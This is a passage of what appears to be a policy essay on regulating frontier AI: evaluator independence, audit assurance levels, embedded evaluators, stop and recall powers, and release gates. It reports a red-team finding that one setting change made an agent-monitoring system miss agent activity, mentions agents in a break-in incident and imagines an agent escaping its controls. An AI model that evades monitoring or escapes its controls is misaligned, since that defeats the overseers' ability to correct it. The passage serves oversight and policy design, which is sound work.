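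A statute can protect conduct instead of job titles, so that criminals could not gain protection just by claiming to be researchers. Anyone would have a defence against civil and criminal claims if they tested only what they needed to, avoided other people's data, did not use the results to cause harm, and reported serious flaws to the developer before publishing them. A developer could still suspend an account in an emergency, but would have to give reasons and let the regulator review the decision within, say, five working days.

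Deeper access, such as the ability to fine-tune a model or use a version without refusals, should go only to researchers the regulator has vetted. The Digital Services Act already has such a scheme for data held by large platforms. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and show that they can keep the data secure. The first requirement would exclude some of the best independent testers of AI models, so an AI law should let them qualify through a sponsor.

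Researchers also need to know how long to wait before they publish. In software security, companies commonly get 90 days to fix a flaw before it is made public. That works for a closed model, which the developer can correct on its own servers. For an open-weight model, there may be no fix that reaches existing copies, so researchers should be free to warn the public immediately that a safeguard fails, while sharing the method for bypassing it only with the regulator.

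## Choosing and supervising the evaluators

An evaluator with full access to a model can still miss a danger, or find one and keep quiet about it. The risk of either depends heavily on who chooses the evaluator and who pays. The developer can test its own model or hire an outside evaluator, the regulator can assign an evaluator it has accredited, or the state can do the testing.

### Four arrangements

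| Arrangement | Who pays | Who picks | Who owns the report | Who is liable for a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer tests itself | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, if the law penalises false statements or poor testing |
| The developer hires an evaluator | The developer | The developer | Usually the developer, depending on the contract | The evaluator, mainly to its client |
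| The regulator assigns an accredited evaluator | Developers, through a levy | The regulator | The regulator | The evaluator, which can also lose its accreditation |
| The state tests | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The state | The state | Often nobody in court, though officials answer to the legislature |

Every law should require developers to test their own models, because outsiders can't examine every version. Self-testing is also quick, and the people who do it know the model well. But these employees may own shares in the company, and reporting a serious danger may delay a product it needs to sell.

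An outside evaluator can confirm a developer's claims, add independence and supply missing expertise, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But an evaluator that a developer hires usually wants the next contract. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out that banning payment by results doesn't remove the pressure to report favourable findings, because future work and continued access may still depend on them.

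The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay their own environmental auditors. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan randomly assigned auditors to some factories. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that other engineers would recheck some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit on particles in smoke, when 59 per cent did. The assigned auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

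The experiment changed several things at once, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment. Measuring smoke is also much easier than evaluating a model. But the experiment is still a good reason to have the regulator assign evaluators for the most dangerous models, such as those that do badly on a screening test. For other models, developers could choose from a list of accredited evaluators.

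A state laboratory has no client to please, and it can use classified knowledge about weapons. But the government may buy from the developer or want it to invest in the country. State testing is most useful for studying dangers that private evaluators cannot safely study and for checking other evaluators' work.

Evaluators' liability is harder to settle. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators, which are much poorer than developers, may refuse to examine the riskiest models if doing so could expose them to huge claims. But an evaluator that faced no claims would have less reason to be careful. The law could make evaluators liable for negligent or dishonest work up to an insurable limit, while leaving the developer fully liable for its model. The legal protection for good-faith researchers should also cover evaluators whose findings a developer dislikes.

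### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers do part of its certification work. Selected employees check designs on the FAA's behalf while remaining on the company's payroll. Boeing had about 1,500 of them when it developed the 737 MAX, and the FAA office that supervised them had just over 40 staff. Brundage and colleagues say Boeing itself certified 96 per cent of the aircraft's parts.

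The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing first described to the FAA a design in which MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees at a time. After flight tests in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

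The FAA failed to see the danger for several reasons:

- **The change in design.** Key FAA engineers did not know about the more powerful version. An international review later found that information about MCAS had reached the agency in fragments, through groups that were not in contact with each other.
- **A bad test result.** In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Congressional investigators found that at least four of the employees who represented the FAA knew about this result, but none of them told the agency.
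- **Misleading statements about training.** Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides what airline pilots must learn. The group left MCAS out of its report on pilot training, and airlines' manuals did not explain it.

In October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. In March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157. In both cases, a faulty sensor reading had made MCAS, an automated flight-control system, push the nose down repeatedly.

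Brundage and colleagues cite an internal survey of the employees who represented the FAA, in which 39 per cent perceived undue pressure from management and 29 per cent feared the consequences of reporting safety concerns.

Congress kept delegation but restricted it. The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 requires the FAA to approve each employee who acts on its behalf at a maker of large passenger aircraft, and to give these employees advisers inside the agency. A company faces penalties if its managers interfere with these employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose systems that can control the aircraft without the pilot's direction, and the FAA can delegate decisions about critical design features only after checking the assumptions about how pilots will respond.

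These changes helped, but they did not make the employees independent. In February 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing's reorganisation still left room for retaliation, particularly over salaries and the order in which staff lost work.

An AI law that relies on a developer's own tests can copy most of the 2020 reform. It should explicitly protect the testers, let them contact the regulator without going through a manager, and penalise anyone who pressures them. It should also require the developer to report material changes made after testing, because otherwise the regulator's file may describe a much less capable system than the current one, as the FAA's did.

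### PIP breast implants

An outside evaluator can also miss a fraud if it looks only at what the manufacturer shows it. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants across Europe. EU law required the company to use a notified body, a private organisation that a state authorises to assess products. PIP chose and paid the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which examined PIP's design file and checked its quality system. The file described an approved medical silicone, but PIP filled many implants with a cheaper industrial one.

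Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times. It announced every visit in advance, and PIP's employees hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. TÜV Rheinland did not test the implants or examine PIP's business records, which could have shown that the company was buying too little of the approved material. French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported an unusual number of ruptures. About 300,000 women worldwide had received the implants.

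A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. In February 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, test devices or examine business records. But if there was evidence that a device might not comply with the rules, the notified body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court left the question of whether patients could claim damages to national law. Germany's highest civil court then rejected Schmitt's claim, but in 2021 an appeal court in Paris found TÜV Rheinland negligent in a case brought by other patients.

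This was a reasonable reading of the law at the time, but it left a gap. A notified body had to investigate if it saw signs of fraud, but it did not have to look where those signs were most likely to be.

The EU has since changed the rules. In 2013, the European Commission recommended unannounced audits at least once every three years. The Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, which has applied since May 2021, requires them at least once every five years, in addition to yearly audits. During an unannounced audit, the notified body must test a sample of devices or check that the manufacturing process matches the approved design.

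Five years would be far too long for AI, because a developer may replace its main model several times in that period. Outside evaluators and the regulator should both make unannounced checks every year. The statute should require evaluators to compare the developer's claims with its logs, even if nothing looks wrong.

### What AI laws require of outside evaluators

#### Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state AI laws (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its thresholds, $500 million in revenue and 10²⁶ operations, are the same as those in California's SB 53.

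The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, contains these rules:

| Subject | Rule |
|---|---|
| Frequency | Once a year, from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later |
| Scope | Compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries and truthful statements |
| Competence | Demonstrated ability, including experience of employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety |
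| Independence | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, though the developer may restrict note-taking and copying |
| Report | Compliance, material deviations, internal controls, methods and conflicts of interest, with the lead auditor's signature |
| Publication | A summary and a redacted report within 30 days |

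The auditor checks the developer's compliance and doesn't have to test any model. A developer that promised weak tests and ran them would therefore pass. A careful auditor might recommend better tests, but the law doesn't require the developer to adopt them.

The independence rules are a good start but incomplete. The developer picks the auditor every year and can replace one that was too critical. The law does not set up accreditation, require auditor rotation, or expressly stop an auditor from selling the developer other services. A court might decide that a large consulting contract is a "financial interest", but the text doesn't settle this.

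Another weakness is that the developer sends the state a redacted report, and even the copy that officials can request may have redactions. The law also exempts unredacted audit reports held by the state from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some. An amendment should require the developer to give the state the full report.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a similar audit requirement. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), it was dropped after months of negotiations in which industry had a lot of influence. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that developers should not choose their own assessors, even under conflict-of-interest rules, and that an independent body should accredit the assessors.

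California is trying to create a supply of evaluators. Its legislature passed SB 813, which would set up a state framework for "independent verification organizations" to assess models and their safeguards, according to ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework*.

#### The European Union

The EU's Code of Practice is closer to requiring an independent test of the model itself. Developers that sign it agree to test systemic-risk models themselves and also to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" evaluate them. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk and experience evaluating models, protect their information systems, and agree to keep commercial secrets.

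Under the Code, a developer does not need an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough, or if it has searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. The Code's example of such a search is a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A developer that offered too little money or time might well find nobody, so the AI Office should ask to see the offer. An internal assessment is enough only if one of the two exceptions applies, so the trade association CCIA is too broad when it describes the Code as letting developers choose internal assessments instead of external ones.

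The term "adequately qualified" is still rather vague. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on the qualifications and independence that evaluators should have. The call covered evaluators that developers hire, but not the experts that the Commission appoints for its own evaluations. Ideally, both groups would have to meet the same standard. Otherwise, a developer could rely on a report from someone the regulator would consider unsuitable.

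### How much an audit can establish

Two audits can both be independent and still differ greatly in how much they prove. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to make the difference clear:

| Level | Time and access | What it can detect | What it cannot detect | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several model versions through an interface, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are hard to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
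| AAL-2, moderate | Months; deeper access to systems, logs, records and staff | Negligence, selective reporting and broken promises in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring system or hardware; collusion | Several million dollars a year |
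| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections and checks on hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, the auditor mostly takes the developer's statements on trust. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's tests to check that the developer ran them as described, and confirms that customers get the model it audited. The proposal treats AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, AAL-3 still looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible.

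Audits should also cover the whole company, because an audit of a single model can be accurate and still mislead. For example, a developer may protect its public model well while its staff use a more capable version with weaker controls. An AAL-1 audit of a public model would probably have missed the weaknesses behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose in OpenAI's internal testing.

The levels let legislators specify how much work an audit must involve. Illinois does not specify this, so a developer could pay for a fairly superficial audit, though the report would have to describe the methods used. A law could require AAL-2 for every large developer and let the regulator demand more after a serious incident. The cost figures are rough estimates, and several people behind the proposal work for organisations that would gain business from mandatory audits.

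### Embedded evaluators

Some weaknesses are visible only from inside a company. In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work at the developer's offices with roughly the access that its own risk assessors have. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how these evaluators combine evidence from testing internal systems directly, questioning staff and attending meetings, and reading records such as incident logs. If a manager says that the company monitors all its AI agents, the evaluators can look for an agent that the monitoring misses.

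In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the company's system for monitoring AI agents. METR found that changing one setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so that the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Another flaw had left some agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours.

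In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two, but needed more time to clarify their questions and get fuller records. They could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

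The pilots show that embedded evaluators can find flaws and work out much of what happened in an incident. But a single evaluator who examined part of one monitoring system could not verify that Anthropic's internal use of AI was safe overall. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms, so readers had to trust it not to redact too much.

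Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. Evaluators would keep editorial control, and developers could redact only narrowly defined kinds of sensitive information. Evaluators would report serious problems first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or another oversight body, and to the government if the company still failed to act. Anthropic's chief executive, and later OpenAI's, committed to hosting embedded evaluators, but either company could reverse that decision. A statute could make the arrangement permanent and let evaluators report directly to the regulator from the start.

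The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps at least two permanent inspectors at each nuclear power plant, and federal bank examiners work continuously inside the largest banks. Inspectors who spend years in one place may become too friendly with the staff, so evaluators who work elsewhere should regularly review their findings.

### Clauses that protect independence

Financial auditing shows what can happen without such rules. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the following year after hiding large debts. Congress responded with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which restricted what auditors could sell to their clients and created a body to supervise them. An AI law could adapt its main provisions as follows:

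Only an accredited evaluator may carry out a mandatory evaluation. No person may lead evaluations of the same developer for more than three years in a row, and an evaluator may not sell the developer any other service during an evaluation, or for two years before or after it. An evaluator that finds a serious danger, a materially false statement or obstruction of its work must tell the regulator within 24 hours. The oversight body must inspect each accredited evaluator every year, and may fine it or withdraw its accreditation.

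**Accreditation** should depend mainly on a practical test. The oversight body could give applicants a model with a hidden dangerous ability and see whether they find it. Certificates and years of experience are weaker evidence in such a young field. Universities and non-profits should be able to apply, as they could under the definition of an AI auditor in a Californian bill analysed by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

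**Rotating the lead evaluator** limits friendships with the developer's staff and lets a new person notice what the last one missed. Sarbanes–Oxley requires the lead partner on an audit to change after five years, and EU medical device rules generally limit lead auditors to three years. The shorter limit suits AI better, but a new lead needs time to learn the developer's systems, so an overlap of a few months would help.

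**The bar on consulting** prevents evaluators from assessing their own work. An evaluator that designs a developer's monitoring system will be reluctant to report later that the system is poor. Telling the developer about a flaw and checking the fix should not count as consulting, since both are part of a useful evaluation.

Dependence on a few clients is harder to avoid. Brundage and colleagues note that other fields often consider a firm too dependent on a client that provides 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An evaluator with six equal clients would get almost 17 per cent from each, and there may not be many more than six large developers. The better solution is to collect a levy from all developers and pay evaluators from a common fund. Anthropic's framework for federal legislation supports pooled funding, licensing and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators, according to *Independent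 Verification Goes Mainstream*, the newsletter of Fathom, which campaigns for such a system. Insurers might also pay for evaluations, because they lose money if they underestimate a risk.

**The duty to report** has a precedent in US securities law. If a company's auditor finds a serious illegal act and management does not deal with it, the auditor reports to the board. The company then has one business day to inform the Securities and Exchange Commission. If it doesn't, the auditor must send the regulator its report, whether or not it resigns. This procedure is too slow for an AI agent that has escaped its controls, so the draft clause requires the evaluator to report directly to the regulator. Developers may object that their staff will speak less openly to evaluators. That is a real drawback, and a good reason to limit the duty to serious matters and give developers time to fix ordinary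 weaknesses before anyone reports them.

**Auditors need an overseer** because a weak audit can look much like a good one from outside. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, created by Sarbanes–Oxley, registers audit firms, sets standards and can fine or ban firms. Each year it inspects the work of the firms with the most clients, and it inspects the others at least every three years. In its 2023 inspections, 46 per cent of the audits it reviewed had at least one serious deficiency. The board deliberately selects many risky audits, so the rate for all audits may be lower, but professional standards still appear to need outside enforcement, even in a mature field.

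Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar non-profit body for AI, with government approval of its standards and board members from outside both industries. One of its best tools would be to have a second evaluator repeat an audit with the same access. At first, there may be only ten or so evaluators to supervise, so a separate unit inside the regulator would be cheaper and quicker to set up than a non-profit. The unit should not report to the officials who assign evaluators, because they may not want to admit that they chose badly.

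### Whether there are enough evaluators

Strict independence rules are of little use if nobody can meet them. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, object that the Illinois law describes a profession that does not exist. They have a point, since Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time employees working on frontier AI safety evaluation. Among the non-profits, METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

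A law limited to frontier developers would need relatively few evaluators. If 15 developers each needed a team of eight for six months a year, that would require 60 full-time evaluators. A permanent team of six at each developer would require 90. Hiring that many would use a large share of today's evaluators and leave fewer for research and public testing, but recruiting and training that many over two years is manageable.

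CCIA argues that mandatory audits would impose inflexible compliance costs without making AI safer. The cost objection is weak for the companies Illinois covers, because a $1 million audit would be less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's revenue. The safety objection is stronger if the audit only compares a developer's conduct with its own promises.

An August article in Fortune (2026) argues that technical talent is not what is lacking, though it accepts that most expertise is inside the companies. That concentration of expertise makes it important to let people leave developers and become evaluators. A former employee should not lead an evaluation of the company they left, or hold its shares while working on one, but could do a narrow technical task under someone else's supervision. Academic researchers are another source of staff, particularly if the oversight body trains them to conduct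 audits.

The EU's experience with medical devices suggests that legislators should plan the change carefully. When stricter rules took effect there in May 2021, authorities had approved only about 20 notified bodies to apply them. Manufacturers faced long queues, and in 2023 the EU postponed the deadlines for many older devices until 2027 or 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that Illinois left roughly a year and a half between the law's passage and the start of the audits. However, the state has no accreditation body that could use this time to prepare.

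A new law could open accreditation at least a year before the first mandatory evaluation, grant provisional accreditation to experienced evaluators, and apply first to the developers of the most capable models. If no accredited evaluator is available, the regulator should do a shorter evaluation itself. An automatic exemption would give developers a reason to apply when they knew every evaluator was busy.

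## Powers to delay, stop and recall a model, and to fine its developer

When an evaluator reports that a model is dangerous, the regulator needs powers that match the size of the problem. A regulator whose only power is a total ban will rarely use it, because most problems are too small to justify one. *Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the lawyer Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, makes this argument and recommends a range of responses that starts with persuasion and ends with closing the business.

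### Eight powers, from mild to severe

An AI law could give the regulator these powers:

| Power | Legal trigger | Evidence needed | Time limit | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require more tests | A gap in the evaluation, a material change or an incident | A stated reason to doubt the existing result | 30 days | Internal review within five working days |
| Attach conditions | The model is acceptably safe only with a particular safeguard | Tests with and without the safeguard | Six months, then a review | Tribunal; the conditions apply meanwhile |
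| Delay release | The developer has not met the standard of proof | A specific open question that more work could answer | 30 days, renewable once | Tribunal ruling within 14 days |
| Restrict use | A released model creates an unacceptable risk in some uses | Tests or incidents that concern those uses | 90 days, renewable on new findings | Tribunal; the order applies meanwhile |
| Order withdrawal | An unacceptable risk that no restriction would remove | A written finding that an independent expert has checked | Until the developer shows that it has fixed the problem, with a review every 90 days | Court hearing within 14 days |
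| Stop training or internal use | A serious and urgent danger inside the company | An incident, or a capability threshold crossed without the required safeguards | 14 days, renewable only by a judge | Court hearing within seven days |
| Fine | A breach of duty, whether or not it caused harm | Proof that a breach is more likely than not | Five years to bring a case | Full appeal on the facts and the amount |
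| Prosecute | Deliberate or reckless deception, or defiance of an order | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | As for other serious crimes | The criminal courts |

The regulator shouldn't have to use these powers in order. An AI agent that has escaped its controls may justify a stop order on the first day. But the regulator should choose the mildest power that would deal with the danger, and explain in writing why a milder one would not.

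The power to set conditions on a release will probably be the most useful in practice. For example, the regulator could let a developer release a model to everyone but require the developer to limit advanced hacking functions to security teams whose identity it has checked. The public would get most of the model's benefit, and the regulator could remove the condition if the safeguards improved.

An order to stop training needs a trigger that doesn't depend on a finished model. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Ayobami, 2025), a policy paper, suggests one as part of a scheme with four risk levels and a fixed response to each. If a model may reach the highest level before its next evaluation and the developer lacks adequate safeguards, training would stop until the safeguards are ready. This rule makes the regulator's decision more predictable, but it relies on forecasts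 of capability, which are often wrong.

Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so a pause does not destroy their work, but it can still be expensive. A developer that rents 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each would pay $4.8 million a day, although it could use the chips for something else during the pause.

### What existing laws and bills allow

#### The European Union

The EU already has several of the stronger powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

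Article 93 oddly sets a vaguer condition for the more severe measure. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but it can ask for a withdrawal if it considers this "necessary and appropriate". The article also sets no time limit on a restriction. A court would still expect the Commission to act proportionately, but a new law should state the conditions for withdrawal explicitly.

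Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a "request" under Article 93. The maximum is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A developer can appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

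#### The American states

The state laws rely mainly on fines after a violation. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation of SB 53. New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither law requires developers to get official approval before releasing a model.

#### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would go much further. It would require developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to take part in the Energy Department's testing programme, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. The Act would ban them from releasing a model without complying, expressly including open-source releases, and would fine violators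 at least $1 million a day.

However, the ban applies only to developers that don't take part in the programme, so a developer that had supplied everything could apparently release a model that had done badly. The bill leaves standards and licensing for later, giving the department 360 days to propose a permanent system that includes them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In September 2026, both senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

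#### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed stop power is in the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The procedure would work as follows:

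1. **Referral.** The largest developers must hire a licensed evaluator. If the evaluator concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary within 72 hours.
2. **Provisional order.** The Secretary can act on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
3. **Hearing.** The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
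4. **Final order.** This requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only after making a new finding.
5. **Court review.** A federal court in Washington can set aside a final order that is arbitrary or unlawful. The order stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

A provisional order lapses after at most 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing on the tenth day and the Secretary takes the full 30 days, only five days remain to issue a final order. The schedule is tight, but the 45-day limit prevents a provisional order from becoming permanent through inaction.

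The order can apply only to certain users, purposes or channels, or only while a particular safeguard is missing. It must include the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary has 14 days to answer a developer's request to lift it. By default, it also covers fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on the original's outputs, so a developer could not escape the order by distilling the model into a new one.

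Anyone who breaks an order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million a day. A person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years. For most other duties, such as publishing a safety framework, the maximum penalty would be $1 million per violation per day, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calls the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI. King likes that it uses licensed evaluators instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. That flexibility is an advantage, but the bill has three weaknesses that a drafter should not copy.

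**The trigger for a stop order is unclear.** The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. Read literally, this definition covers a risk that exists now, even if the harm is years away. A court might accept that reading, which would allow a stop order for almost any model with a dangerous ability, or it might require that an attack be close.

**The bill's milder powers are weak.** The Under Secretary, a new official who would run the regime, could order extra assessments of the largest developers at any time. But if the evaluator finds a developer's safeguards inadequate, the bill requires the developer only to describe what it has done or intends to do about them. Regulations might require corrections, but the bill itself doesn't. If "imminent" is read narrowly, the government could do little about a model that was clearly too risky but not yet an emergency.

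The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Under Secretary can raise that threshold but not lower it. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer operations than that. Unless the bill's rules for counting operations put those models above the threshold, the Secretary could not issue an emergency order against them, even after a serious incident.

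The bill would also bar states from imposing new duties on developers in the areas it covers. Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of this ban.

#### Other federal proposals

Republican senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic senator Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, according to Reuters reporting relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). A company could challenge a decision to block its model in federal court. As of mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have.

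A separate House bill from Ted Lieu would require companies to have a "kill switch" and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to shut down a model in certain emergencies (Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026)).

#### The United Kingdom

AISI has no power to act on its own findings, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to create a power to restrict or halt deployment. The committee also says that decisions about acceptable risk must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. This is consistent with ministers setting the general limits, but letting a minister decide each case would be a mistake.

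### Three kinds of release gate

A regulator cannot delay a model's release if it first hears about the model on the day it comes out. The law therefore has to specify what happens before release, and there are three main approaches.

Under a **licence**, the developer can't release the model until the regulator approves it, so a slow regulator delays the release. US drug law works this way.

Under **notification with a waiting period**, the developer tells the regulator about the model and can release it after a fixed time unless the regulator objects. American merger law works this way. Companies that plan a large merger notify the government and normally wait 30 days. Officials can demand more information, which extends the wait until 30 days after the companies supply it. If officials still object, they must ask a court to block the deal. In the 2023 fiscal year, companies gave notice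 of about 1,800 transactions, and officials demanded more information in about 2 per cent of them.

With **free release and later correction**, the developer decides for itself and the regulator acts if something goes wrong, as with American cars.

We can compare the three using invented numbers. Suppose developers release 100 covered models a year, of which five are dangerous. A full review takes one team eight weeks, catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe ones. In the waiting-period system, a team first spends two weeks on each model, then sends 90 per cent of the dangerous models and 20 per cent of the safe ones to a full review.

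| | Licence | Waiting period | Free release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models released | 1 | 1.4 | 5 |
| Safe models wrongly blocked | 9.5 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Average delay | 8 weeks | 3.9 weeks | None |
| Work before release | 800 team-weeks | 388 team-weeks | None |

If a team works 45 weeks a year, the licence requires about 18 teams and the waiting period about nine. The European AI Office's 36 evaluation staff could form nine teams of four, but only if they did nothing else.

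In this example, the waiting period lets through one extra dangerous model every two and a half years, but it halves the work and wrongly blocks far fewer safe models. The comparison probably makes the waiting period look slightly better than it is, because the safe models that fail the first look may also be harder to judge in a full review. Free release is the quickest and takes the least work, but the regulator learns about all five dangerous models from their effects on the public.

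The trade depends on how much harm a dangerous model could do. One extra release is tolerable if the worst result is a wave of fraud that the developer can stop by changing a filter. It isn't tolerable if the model could help someone start an epidemic. The best solution is to use all three gates:

- A model that scores above the set level on the screening test needs approval, since its developer already has to prove its case before release.
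- Other covered models go through a waiting period of 14 days, which the regulator can extend once by 30 days if it gives reasons.
- Minor updates go out immediately, with a short record for later inspection.

The waiting period should start only when the developer has filed a complete application. Otherwise, a developer could send half the evidence and let the time run out.

### What a recall needs

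Since 1966, American law has dealt with unsafe cars that are already on the road. To make recalls work, it requires the manufacturer to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it. State registration records show who owns each car, so the manufacturer can write to the owners. The manufacturer must repair or replace the car for free, or refund the owner. Dealers may not sell an affected new car until they have fixed it. The manufacturer also tells the regulator how many cars it has repaired.

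Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, partly because a contested one can take years. In 1983, the US government sued General Motors (GM) to force a recall of 1.1 million cars, arguing that their rear wheels locked too easily under braking. GM won in 1987, but if the government had been right, owners would have spent those four years driving cars with defective brakes. An order to withdraw an AI model therefore has to take effect before the appeal ends.

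The weakest point is the manufacturer's duty to report. GM employees knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could cut the engine and disable the airbags. The company recalled 2.6 million cars for it only in 2014, and its compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The regulator fined GM $35 million, the most the law allowed and about 0.02 per cent of the company's revenue in the previous year. Congress raised the maximum to $105 million in 2015.

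A hosted model, which runs on the developer's servers, is much easier to recall than a car. The developer can switch it off or return to an older version within hours, and customers don't have to do anything. Tesla recalled about two million cars in a similar way in December 2023, with a software update to its Autopilot system. But four months later, the car safety regulator opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, because some updated cars had crashed. An AI regulator should therefore test the corrected model before it lifts a restriction.

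Shutting down a model suddenly could hurt people who depend on it, such as patients at a hospital that uses it to sort urgent cases. The law should require developers to keep a safe older version ready to run, and let the regulator give essential services a few days to switch. Developers should also keep a list of the companies that run copies of the model on their own servers, because a recall has to reach them too.

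### Why recall fails for open weights

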